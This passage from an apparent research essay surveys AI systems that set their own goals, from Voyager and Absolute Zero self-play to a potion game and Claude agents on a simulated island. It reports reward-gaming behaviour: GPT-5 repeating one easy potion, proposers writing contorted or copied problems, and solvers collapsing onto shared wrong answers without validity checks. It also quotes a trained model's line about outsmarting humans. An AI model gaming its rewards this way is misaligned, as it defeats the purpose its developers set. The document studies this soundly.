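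IMAGINE also has to judge its own success, so it learns a reward function from the partner's descriptions and uses it to score attempts at all its goals, including the imagined ones. This works if the function captures a general feature of growing, such as getting bigger. If it has learned something specific to animals, it may reject a plant that has grown or accept one that hasn't. A learner that composes new goals therefore needs both the skill to reach them and a test of success that works in cases it has never seen.

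IMAGINE requires its designers to specify less in advance than the robot with joysticks does. They don't give it a list of goals or a separate test for each one, but they did write the partner, which selects what to describe, and the procedure for recombining words.

### Minecraft and newer virtual worlds

By 2023, language models could propose goals based on their training text, without a partner to teach them the words. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make the tools they need to gather better materials. For example, a wooden pickaxe can mine stone, but mining iron requires at least a stone pickaxe.

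In each cycle, GPT-4 received a description of the player's surroundings and belongings and lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposed the next task and wrote a program to carry it out. If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages and tried again. Another call to GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. Successful programs went into a library, and later programs could reuse them. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task, but it could propose the failed one again later.

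Voyager found 63 different items in 160 cycles, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods the researchers compared it with. It made iron tools in all three runs and diamond tools in one. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposed tasks with tasks in a random order, Voyager found 93 per cent fewer items.

Voyager has ready-made commands for walking and digging, so it does not have to learn to move. When it takes up a task, the missing means is usually a plan or a resource. For example, it may decide to make an iron pickaxe when it has no furnace and no program for smelting, both of which it can get. GPT-4's weights do not change, so everything Voyager learns is in the library and its list of past tasks.

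It is hard to tell whether Voyager could already achieve these goals when it set them. It did not attempt each task many times from the same starting point, so nobody measured a success rate. Many tasks may have been well within reach, as the designers intended. The model chose the tasks, but the designers instructed it in the prompt to discover as many different things as possible and to avoid making the next task too hard, because the player might not yet have the resources or skills.

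Voyager also drew on a great deal of human experience, because GPT-4's training data included text about Minecraft. The model could therefore provide information such as why iron is useful and roughly how to get it. This made its proposals much better informed than a random joystick path, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the order in which Voyager learned things came from Voyager and how much came from people who had written guides to the game.

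Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. People normally tell it what to do, but after learning from recordings of human players, it can also train without human instructions in a game it has never played. A Gemini model gives it tasks and estimates how well it has done, and the next version trains on the stored results. According to Google DeepMind, later versions succeed at tasks that earlier ones failed, without new human demonstrations. The company also ran this process in worlds that another of its models, Genie 3, generated from descriptions.

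Google DeepMind calls this "self-directed play". That description fits only if the task-setter and the player count as one system, because the player does not choose its own tasks. Both come from Gemini, so it is reasonable to treat them as one system, much like Alice and Bob. On that reading, SIMA 2 sets itself some goals that it cannot yet reach and keeps the record of its failures for training. The same family of models also judges success, so an error in the judge could teach the player to do the wrong thing. Google DeepMind says that SIMA 2 still struggles with long, multi-step tasks and with checking whether it has reached a goal.

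*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict its own competence at goals described in words, and chooses goals by how fast its predicted competence is changing. Because the prediction draws on similarities in meaning, progress at growing one plant can raise the estimated progress for another that the learner has never tried. This partly solves the problem that an untried goal shows no progress, but if the learner is also failing at all the similar goals, the estimated progress is still zero.

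### How the designs handle failure

These systems differ most in how they treat goals that are too hard. Alice is rewarded most when Bob fails, and PowerPlay accepts a task only if its old solver fails at it. Both can favour goals like these because a solution is already known. Alice has just demonstrated one, and PowerPlay has found a change to the solver that works. The other designs have no guarantee that a goal can be reached, so they steer the learner away from goals it keeps failing to reach. AMIGo penalises the teacher for setting them, a rule based on learning progress mostly ignores them, and Voyager postpones them.

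This is sensible when the aim is to learn as many skills as possible, but none of these learners would spend weeks practising a goal it kept failing to reach, as the child might. A designer could easily program one to do so, but it would then need some way to tell a slow start from an impossible task. The child has some evidence that the task is possible, because she has seen somebody else succeed.

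The table compares the designs at the moment when they set a goal.

| System | Who proposes the goal | Who lacks the means | Is the goal known to be feasible? | Selection rule that the designers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPlay (2011) | A search over pairs of tasks and changes to the solver | The old solver; the new one already succeeds | Yes, since it accepts a task only with a working solution | Take the first pair that adds a task and loses no old ones |
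| Asymmetric self-play (2017, 2021) | Alice, by reaching a state | Bob | Yes in the repeat version; in the reverse version, only if actions can be undone | Reward Alice when Bob is slow or fails |
| AMIGo (2020) | A teacher network | The student, at times | No | Reward goals that the student reaches slowly; penalise quick successes and failures |
| Robot with joysticks (2017) | The learner, from a list of objects | The same learner | No; many goals are impossible | Choose objects at random or mostly by learning progress |
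| IMAGINE (2020) | The learner, by recombining descriptions | The same learner | No for imagined goals | Pick from both known and imagined goals |
| Voyager (2023) | GPT-4 | The player, which may lack a program or materials | No, but the model knows the game | Seek variety, avoid tasks that are too hard, put failed ones off |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | A Gemini model | The agent, on tasks that it fails | No | Gemini sets tasks and scores attempts; later versions train on the results |
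| MAGELLAN (2025) | The learner, from goals in words | The same learner, at times | No | Favour goals with high predicted learning progress |

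## Language models that write problems for themselves to solve

GPT-4 chose what Voyager should try next in Minecraft, but playing the game never changed GPT-4's weights. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on problems the models write themselves, so each problem can change what a model can do next. A proposer writes a task and a solver attempts it. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions.

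Researchers have language models write their own problems mostly for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. People write such tasks slowly, and a model learns little from a task once it always solves it.

### The loop in Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks built from short Python programs. In each task, the solver must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

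Suppose the model writes a function that reverses a list and then drops the first item, and picks the input [4, 7, 9]. For a task of predicting the output, a round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives some of its own earlier tasks, with an instruction to write a different one. It writes the function and the input.
2. Python runs the function twice. The task is valid if the function returns something without an error, uses no banned software packages and gives the same output both times. Here the output is [7, 4], and the task goes into a store.
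3. The same model, now the solver, sees the function and the input and has to predict the output without running the code. It attempts the task several times, and a correct answer earns 1.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely. It also makes the model more likely to write tasks like the ones that earned the proposer a high reward.

In this kind of task, the model can write a problem without knowing the answer, because running the code in Python produces the answer. This also shows that an answer exists, much as Alice's demonstration shows that Bob's task is possible.

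The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small model specialised in programming, and supplied only one example task, a function that returns its input unchanged. The model's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people.

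Rewarding the proposer accounted for only a small part of such gains. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver in a related model but gave the proposer no reward, the model's average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 under the full method. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came without training in choosing good tasks.

### Which problems earn a reward

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

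r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

Suppose the solver makes k = 8 attempts at each task. One success gives a solve rate of 0.125 and a reward of 0.875. Seven successes give a reward of 0.125. Eight successes give no reward because the task was too easy, and zero successes also give none.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solver's true chance of success, p. If p is 2 per cent, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent, so about 15 per cent of batches contain at least one success. With k attempts, the average reward for a task is 1 − (1 − p)^k − p, which is the chance of at least one success minus the success rate.

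| True chance of success | Chance of at least one success in 8 | Average reward for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.007 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 26% | 91% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.50 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The proposer therefore gets the most reward, on average, for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. A task the solver gets right 2 per cent of the time brings a fifth as much, and one it never solves brings nothing. The rule thus favours goals at the edge of the solver's ability and excludes those wholly beyond it. It excludes them because, when all eight attempts score the same, the training procedure has no better attempt to reinforce, as with the robot arm that never stacks a cube.

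How hard the most rewarding tasks are depends partly on k, the number of attempts the solver makes at each task. With 100 attempts, a task that the solver gets right 2 per cent of the time would have an 87 per cent chance of being solved at least once, and the most rewarding tasks would be those that the solver gets right about 4.5 per cent of the time. More attempts would let the proposer set harder tasks but would take more computing time.

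### Difficulty and usefulness

A solver can learn different things from two tasks with the same solve rate. One program may be hard to follow because it uses an unfamiliar idea, and another because it involves a lot of tedious arithmetic. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how practice on a task would change the solver.

The estimate uses the gradient of the solver's error on a task, which is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the error. *CompassPlay* compares the gradient for a proposed task with the gradient for a set of reference problems. If the two point the same way, a small step of training on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and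 −1 if they are opposed. Only tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts and wrong in others are eligible, so the rule still excludes goals that the solver never reaches.

The researchers used 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions as the reference, while the solver practised only on code. Average accuracy on coding tests was 46.6 per cent before training, 56.9 after training with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward and 58.4 after training with the new reward. On mathematics tests, the three figures were 40.5, 47.7 and 50.4.

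The gain in mathematics is less certain than it looks, because each average covers only three runs and the new method's runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The new reward also takes more computing. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), the new method led by about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. In another run, the researchers trained only the solver, which scored 48.0 in mathematics, slightly more than the average with the difficulty reward.

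*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) presents PROPEL, a method for reducing the time spent measuring solve rates. One attempt to repair a bug in a real software project can take tens of minutes. PROPEL runs the solver on a collection of tasks once, before the proposer's training starts. A small classifier called a probe then learns to predict, from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the proposer, whether the solver would succeed at a task in one, two or three of eight attempts. During training, the proposer's reward comes from the probe, and the solver doesn't run.

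On programming puzzles, training the proposer raised the share of tasks in the target range from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent for a smaller solver and from 5.3 to 12.6 per cent for a larger one. For bugs in software projects, where the target was one or two successes in three attempts, a single training run raised the share from 9.8 to 19.6 per cent. The tasks were better matched to the solver, but these figures do not measure how much a solver learned from them.

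The probe's success suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about which tasks will be hard, even if the model does not use it when writing tasks. This is not quite knowledge of the model's own limits, because in the programming puzzles the proposer and the solver were different models, so the probe was predicting what the solver could do.

### Partial credit for longer tasks

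*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) trains models on tasks that take a long series of actions, unlike a programming puzzle, which needs only one answer. The tasks are set in simulated environments, including a household described in text and a set of everyday apps. The proposer explores the environment, states a task and then carries it out, marking subtasks as it completes them. The software saves the environment's state at each mark. The solver starts from the same initial state and is given only the task description. Its reward is 1 if it reaches the saved final state, and otherwise the share of subtasks it completed.

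Suppose a solver fails all eight attempts at a task with four subtasks. With partial credit, an attempt that completes two subtasks scores 0.5 and one that completes none scores 0, so training can favour the better attempt. If each failed attempt is equally likely to complete no subtasks or one, the chance that all eight get the same score is 2 × 0.5⁸, or less than 1 per cent.

In Explorer-Zero, a goal that the solver never reaches can still guide its training. The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the solver's success rate, so it is highest when half the attempts succeed and zero when none do. But a valid task also earns bonuses for the number of subtasks and the variety of the proposer's actions, even if the solver never finishes it. Explorer-Zero therefore leaves more room than Absolute Zero for goals beyond the solver's competence, although the proposer has already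 reached each goal itself.

In AppWorld, the environment with apps, a model trained this way completed 59.7 per cent of the test tasks. The strongest competing self-play method reached 51.9 per cent, and ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks written by people reached 62.7 per cent. Smaller models trained this way outscored the same self-play method by 18.7 points in the household environment and by 7.2 points in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, creating AppWorld's human-written data took five months, so coming within three points of ordinary reinforcement learning without that data is useful.

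### Invalid, contorted and copied problems

A model that writes its own tasks can write useless ones. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed the validity check from a training loop like Absolute Zero's. Before training, their model correctly predicted a program's output about 14 per cent of the time. Training with the check raised this to between 67 and 71 per cent, depending on the rewards, while training without it reduced accuracy to below 1 per cent under every reward they tried.

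One cause was that the proposer wrote programs whose output could vary between runs, so a correct prediction might not match the recorded answer. The researchers also tested a solver that never learned the true answers and was rewarded for agreeing with its own other attempts. This solver reached 67 per cent accuracy with the check, but without it, its attempts soon converged on the same wrong answers and earned almost the maximum reward. Accuracy was still 65 per cent when the check let through a fifth of the invalid programs, but fell to 0.4 per cent when it let through two-fifths.

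Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every accepted program has exactly one answer. Without the check, a solver marked against the true answers stayed near its starting level. The solver seems to need a dependable test of success, which is also part of what makes something a goal.

Valid problems can be hard without being useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave a model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one as practice. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it began to write long, convoluted statements, and eventually over 80 per cent of them had conclusions of the form "A or B".

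The researchers added a third role, the Guide, a copy of the original model that scores each practice theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. The contorted statements then stayed about as rare among the practice theorems as among the targets. Much of the Guide's scoring standard came from the researchers, who read through generated problems, noted the flaws and wrote instructions to mark them down.

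Curves fitted to the results suggest that this method would eventually solve 7 per cent more of the theorems than the best ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more of them than a 671-billion-weight model solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, because it had produced 6.3 million pieces of text by then and was credited with every theorem it had proved in any round.

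*CompassPlay* uses the same theorems in a second experiment and reports a different failure. The proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof served as the reference for the proposer's reward. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem with new names. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept near-copies below 0.5 per cent from round 60 onwards. With this correction, the method took 93 rounds to solve as many theorems as the difficulty reward had solved in 150, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. By round 150, it had solved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, in one run each. The method therefore saved time but hardly extended what the solver could prove.

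Wolf and colleagues found that a proposer rewarded by one probe tended to settle on a single topic. Basing the reward on the lowest score from several probes made this less common, and the proposer still produced 86 per cent more suitable tasks than the untrained one. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with planning problems, such as how best to run a supply chain. A problem earns no reward if standard optimisation software cannot solve it, and earns more if its constraints interact. This worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

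Progress can stall even when the problems are sound. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, learning was fast for 160 steps and slower until about step 440, then stopped. By then, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks qualified for training, and the researchers suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. Bailey and colleagues found that freezing the proposer also held the solver back, because it soon exhausted a fixed range of problems. Absolute Zero got only a small benefit from rewarding its proposer, but its two roles shared weights, so the proposer kept changing as the solver learned, even without that reward.

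### Exercises and goals

Absolute Zero passes the test of selection for individual problems, because nobody assigned the model any particular function to work on. The researchers did fix the kinds of task, the instruction to write something different, and the reward. In PROPEL, one model writes programming puzzles for another to solve, so the two pass the test only if they count as one system, as with Alice and Bob.

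Absolute Zero mostly fails the test of low initial success, because it rewards the proposer most for tasks that the solver can already do some of the time. The proposer will sometimes write a task that is beyond the solver, but eight failures in eight attempts are not enough to establish that, since the solver's true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The program also does little to pass the test of effort. If every attempt at a valid task fails, the task stays in the store and may come up again, but only by chance. The program does not seek out unsolved tasks or write easier ones that lead up to them. One model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues treat this as a safety concern, which seems sensible, but such a sentence is evidence of a goal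 only if the model's behaviour is organised around that goal.

By contrast, the theorem-proving system of Bailey and colleagues keeps returning to theorems it has never proved, for up to 200 rounds, and writes practice problems for each of them. As the solver got closer to proving a theorem, more of the practice problems written for that theorem were at a suitable level to train on. This is much like the child's weeks of practice against the wall. But the researchers picked the theorems, so the system chose only the subgoals.

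Whether a self-written problem is a goal depends on whether the model is writing it or solving it. For the solver, the problem is a goal only during the attempt. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model had to find an input that made a program return 1. It tried several inputs, worked out what each would produce, and stopped when one gave the right result. Until then, its reasoning was organised around a definite outcome with a clear test.

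For the proposer, a problem is something it produces for a reward, and under the difficulty rule any other valid problem with the same solve rate would have earned just as much. A piano teacher who writes finger exercises is in a similar position. Her pupil tries to play each exercise correctly, but she wants the pupil to become a better pianist and would replace any exercise with another that worked equally well. The problems in these systems are likewise mainly training material, which the solver briefly takes up as goals.

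This could change if the model also chose the unsolved theorems in Bailey and colleagues' design. It would then be practising for goals it had picked itself and could not yet reach, and it would pass all three tests as long as it did not drop the hard ones.

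## What language-model agents do when the goal is left to them

In self-play, researchers write the reward that shapes which problems a model proposes. They can also observe what a trained language model does when they give it no task. They usually run the model as an agent, using a program that carries out the actions it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next action. The findings so far look contradictory. In a game about potions, most models settled on one goal and kept choosing it. On a simulated island, agents climbed towers, invented sports and kept trying to get to places they could not reach at first.

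### Choosing among six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about alchemy. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to brew and then the ingredients, in order. If the order matches the potion's recipe, the flask fills; otherwise it stays empty. The recipes never change, but the player has to find them by trying. Some potions need two ingredients out of four, which allows 12 orders, and others need all four, which allows 24. Some recipes also share hidden parts, so solving one potion helps with another.

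Players practiced on assigned potions for 12 turns, then chose freely for 144. In a surprise test afterward, they had to brew each of the six potions four times, along with two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. People earned no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, so those who tried to learn them presumably wanted to.

At the start, every potion is almost beyond the player's competence, because a first guess is right only 8 per cent of the time for a two-ingredient potion and 4 per cent for a four-ingredient one. The player lacks knowledge of the recipes, which she can gain by elimination. If she never repeats a wrong order, she will find a two-ingredient recipe in 6.5 tries on average and a four-ingredient recipe in 12.5. In the version of the game that Molinaro and colleagues print, four potions need two ingredients and two need four, so she would need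 at most 96 turns to find all six recipes.

On average, people brewed the potion they had chosen on 40 per cent of the free turns and scored 64 per cent on the same potions in the surprise test. They chose two-ingredient potions 61 per cent of the time. Picking at random from the printed menu would give 67 per cent, so people leaned slightly towards the harder potions. They typically learned the recipes gradually and then rehearsed them in rotation. Many also searched in a fixed order, so they only had to remember where they had got to. They tried the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on.

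The human data come from an earlier study, *Latent learning progress drives autonomous goal selection in human reinforcement learning* (Molinaro, Colas, Oudeyer and Collins, 2024), whose title states its main conclusion. Latent progress is progress that does not yet show in a person's results. Suppose someone has ruled out ten of the twelve orders for a potion. Her success rate is still zero, so a rule based on changes in success rate would give her no reason to continue. But she knows only two orders are left, so this is a good time to continue. A learner that could estimate this kind of progress would have a reason to work on a goal it had never reached.

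### Which models kept to one potion

The models played a text version of the game, with the results of all earlier turns in the prompt. Each played it 50 times. The models were GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, which its developers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Their makers have since released stronger models than most of these.

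| Player | Success on freely chosen potions | Success on the same potions in the surprise test | Share of choices that were two-ingredient potions | Share of choices that repeated the previous potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% |
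| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, using the website | 27% | 18% | 93% | 84% |

GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its median score in the surprise test was 17 per cent, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 behaved similarly. Molinaro and colleagues compare this behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system exploits a known way of getting positive feedback. The comparison seems slightly harsh, because the instructions never asked the players to learn all six recipes, and a player who only wants full flasks should do what GPT-5 did. People succeeded less often partly because they kept choosing potions they could not yet brew.

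Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stayed with one potion, but it hardly ever brewed it. In all 50 games, its favourite was the first potion on the list, and in the median game it never filled the flask. It must have kept repeating orders that had already failed, because it failed more than a hundred times and a player who never repeats a wrong order succeeds within 24 tries. Claude kept its goal, a little like the child practising her handstand, but it did not organise its efforts around that goal, so it fails the test of effort. The failure may have depended on the setting, since Claude's success rate rose to 45 per cent when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and left the structure of the game unchanged.

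Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It picked easy potions and repeated its choices about as often as people did, and it learned nearly every recipe. It failed on about 43 of its 144 free turns. Finding six recipes by elimination would take about 45 failures on average, or somewhat fewer after the practice turns, so most of Gemini's failures probably came from learning potions it could not yet brew. This looks like choosing goals beyond its competence and then working on them, though it could choose from only six potions. Gemini still differed from people in that its scores varied much less from one game to the next and it seldom searched through the ingredients in list order.

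Molinaro and colleagues tried several ways of making the models behave more like people. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success rate to 99 per cent, but it repeated its choice 98 per cent of the time. Qwen3 changed more, repeating its choice on 69 per cent of turns instead of 94. Gemini scored 100 per cent in the surprise test and rotated through the potions more than people did. Most of the models changed little when they were told they were students earning course credit, or when the potions and ingredients were replaced with invented words.

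To test whether the text format explained why the models chose differently from people, the researchers had GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a web browser, play a copy of the original game on a website. It did worse than GPT-5, often choosing the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked. It may have had trouble seeing or using the page, so the test does not isolate how it chooses goals. But the result gives no sign that the models would have chosen like people if they had played the version people played.

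A second game measured how long players stay with a goal after a better one appears. Players filled nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and lost what was already in the net if they switched to another animal. People tend to hold on to a half-full net for too long. Gemini and Qwen3 did this about as much as people, and GPT-5 did it more. Claude switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those, while Centaur switched too readily. Gemini filled about as many nets as people did, although the human data were public and could have been in its training text. Claude's results in both games show why persistence is poor evidence of goal pursuit unless someone also checks how the system responds to failure.

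### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. Every agent was named Eko and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The island has platforms of various heights, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent reads the position and size of each object as text. It can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things, and it gets no score for anything it does.

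Each session starts with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stops, an automatic message tells it to continue doing whatever it wants. Every hour, the software restores the island to its original state and clears the agent's conversation, but the agent keeps its own files. These include a diary of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent has written.

In its first hour, agent 9 set itself the goal of reaching the top of the Spire, tried, and failed. The Spire is about twice as high as the Summit, the platform next to it, so the agent could not just jump across. It had also noted as a fact that it could not place the rock anywhere. In the second hour, it tried placing the rock at a greater height, succeeded, and wrote that the rock "might be the key to reaching the Spire after all".

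The agent carried the rock up to the Summit, put it down, climbed onto it and jumped, but fell short. It went back down for a cube, climbed up again and threw the cube on top of the rock. Then it added another cube, climbed the stack and jumped onto the Spire. In its final notes, it described the route in ten steps and recorded that with only one cube on the rock, the jump falls about half a unit short.

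Agent 1 took longer. According to a summary that a language model wrote from the agent's logs, it picked out the Spire in its first hour and called the climb "the ambitious part". It twice broke off in that hour to do something else, and later came back with a different method. It tried standing on a block it was carrying, throwing blocks up from the Summit and stacking two blocks, and it reached the top in the fifth hour with the help of the rock. Its conversation was cleared every hour, so it must have either kept the goal in its files or chosen the Spire again each time.

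Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Three stacked cubes into a column, and the other five used the rock as a step.

Agent 9 does quite well on the three tests for a self-set goal beyond current competence. Nobody told it to climb the Spire, although the Spire is a fairly obvious choice because it has a name and is the tallest thing on a small island. The agent organised its efforts around the goal, looking for ways to gain height, correcting a mistaken note and fetching what it needed. It could already jump, carry and place things, so it mainly lacked a plan.

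The test of low initial success is harder to apply, because one failed attempt doesn't establish a success rate near zero. None of the thirteen agents reached the top in the first hour, but not all of them tried. In a later experiment, Cloos and colleagues told inexperienced agents to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, and they averaged 3.5 within an hour. So an agent that had just arrived probably couldn't reach the Spire, but an hour or two of work could be enough.

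Many of the agents' other goals were well within their abilities. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground with cubes, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, checking its list each time for a shape it had not yet made. The agents also dropped goals easily. Agent 9 was testing how far it could throw the ring when the ring went into the sea, so it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. A language model that searched the logs of 23 runs, including runs with other models, found 682 episodes of play, of which 520 began and ended within a single hour.

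### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen agents four assigned tasks, with an hour for each, and compared these agents with thirteen others whose notes were blank. Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | With blank notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five cubes high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
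| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only four cubes | Every agent built higher than four cubes |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two such towers, so the first task requires making new cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. Nearly all the agents had discovered this trick during their thirty hours. When the researchers deleted every mention of the trick from agent 2's notes, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed about the same.

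The third task requires throwing a cube in the middle of a jump. A cube thrown straight up from the ground doesn't reach the top of the Spire, but one thrown mid-jump goes much higher because it keeps part of the thrower's upward speed. Six agents worked this out. Agent 1 noticed that one of its throws had gone about six units higher than expected, guessed the reason, and correctly predicted that a throw made while falling would go lower than one made from standing. The researchers had not known about this rule, which a coding assistant had added when it wrote the simulation.

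With this trick deleted from its notes, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a cube onto the Spire. But it put more objects on the Spire, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. These deletion experiments used only three agents, with five runs for each version on each task. They show that notes can preserve a skill, but they do not measure how much any one note contributed to the whole group's advantage.

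Some of the agents' notes were wrong. Agent 7 had written that it should build towers by throwing cubes because placing them was unreliable, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised itself not to waste time on it. In thirty hours it never got onto a raised platform, although other agents on identical islands climbed them regularly.

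Agent 12's mistake matters for goals as well as skills. An agent that gives up on impossible goals has to judge which ones are impossible, and agent 12 judged wrongly and never checked. Agent 9 had made a similar mistake about the rock, but it got onto the Spire by trying again.

One agent corrected its own test of success while juggling. In its twenty-second hour, agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes. The program reported ten catches of each cube in a row, and the agent built a monument to celebrate. It then tried for fifty and apparently got them, but the whole run had taken 2.4 seconds, and a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent worked out that, after the first round, it had been grabbing the cubes again before they got away.

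The agent cancelled the record even though nobody was checking it. It added a longer wait between catches and failed on the second round. It then lengthened the wait again and completed ten genuine rounds in about 31 seconds. It also corrected its notes so that a later session would not repeat the mistake. Holding itself to a standard has some bearing on whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense, and it shows that the agent distinguished its goal of juggling from the number its program had printed.

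### Whether the goals were really the agents' own

One objection is that the researchers in effect told the agents to behave like this, since the main runs included a file describing Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of things the agents did. This answers much of the objection, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in only five runs.

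The agents in those five runs still had other encouragement. They received automatic messages to carry on, and their blank notes included instructions to record techniques, mistakes and hypotheses, which hinted that there was something to discover. They were also reset every hour, a step the researchers introduced because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Some of the persistence in these runs therefore comes from the program around the model.

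Another problem is that Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the agents' activities into categories, so the same model was both subject and observer, and another Claude model rated how playful the episodes were. A language model might read too much purpose into actions that come with enthusiastic commentary, which is a good reason for caution about the counts of play episodes. This matters less for the Spire, because the simulation recorded each agent's position, and the eight agents that claimed to have reached the top had done so. The scores on the later tasks are also based on what happened on the island.

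The hardest objection to assess is that the goals may echo human writing. People have written a great deal about climbing the highest peak, and a machine isolated from human culture would be unlikely to invent bowling, basketball or constellations. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, found a clearer example with Qwen3-4B, a small model they instructed to propose and carry out its own tasks. Left to itself over many runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It solved its own tasks very well, which suggests that few of them were beyond its ability.

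Cloos and colleagues reply that their agents were in a world they had never seen and learned things there that later helped them. This is good evidence that the agents were not just reciting a script, but it concerns how they pursued their goals more than where the goals came from. Agent 9 could have taken the idea of climbing the Spire from adventure stories and still have had to find out for itself that the rock would bear its weight. The child got the idea of a handstand from an older girl, but we do not usually conclude that the goal is not hers. A borrowed goal is less original, but a system can still select a goal it did not invent.

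### Agents that mostly wait

Other agents have done far less when nobody gave them a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, the working files of four invented public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. The files contained problems an agent could deal with, including overdue decisions and inconsistent records. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and the instructions were as open as "Do what you want."

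Under these open instructions, the agents read the records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs, so in most of the open runs they could have written a document but didn't. In about a third of the open runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. This may be because developers train these models mainly to do what people ask.

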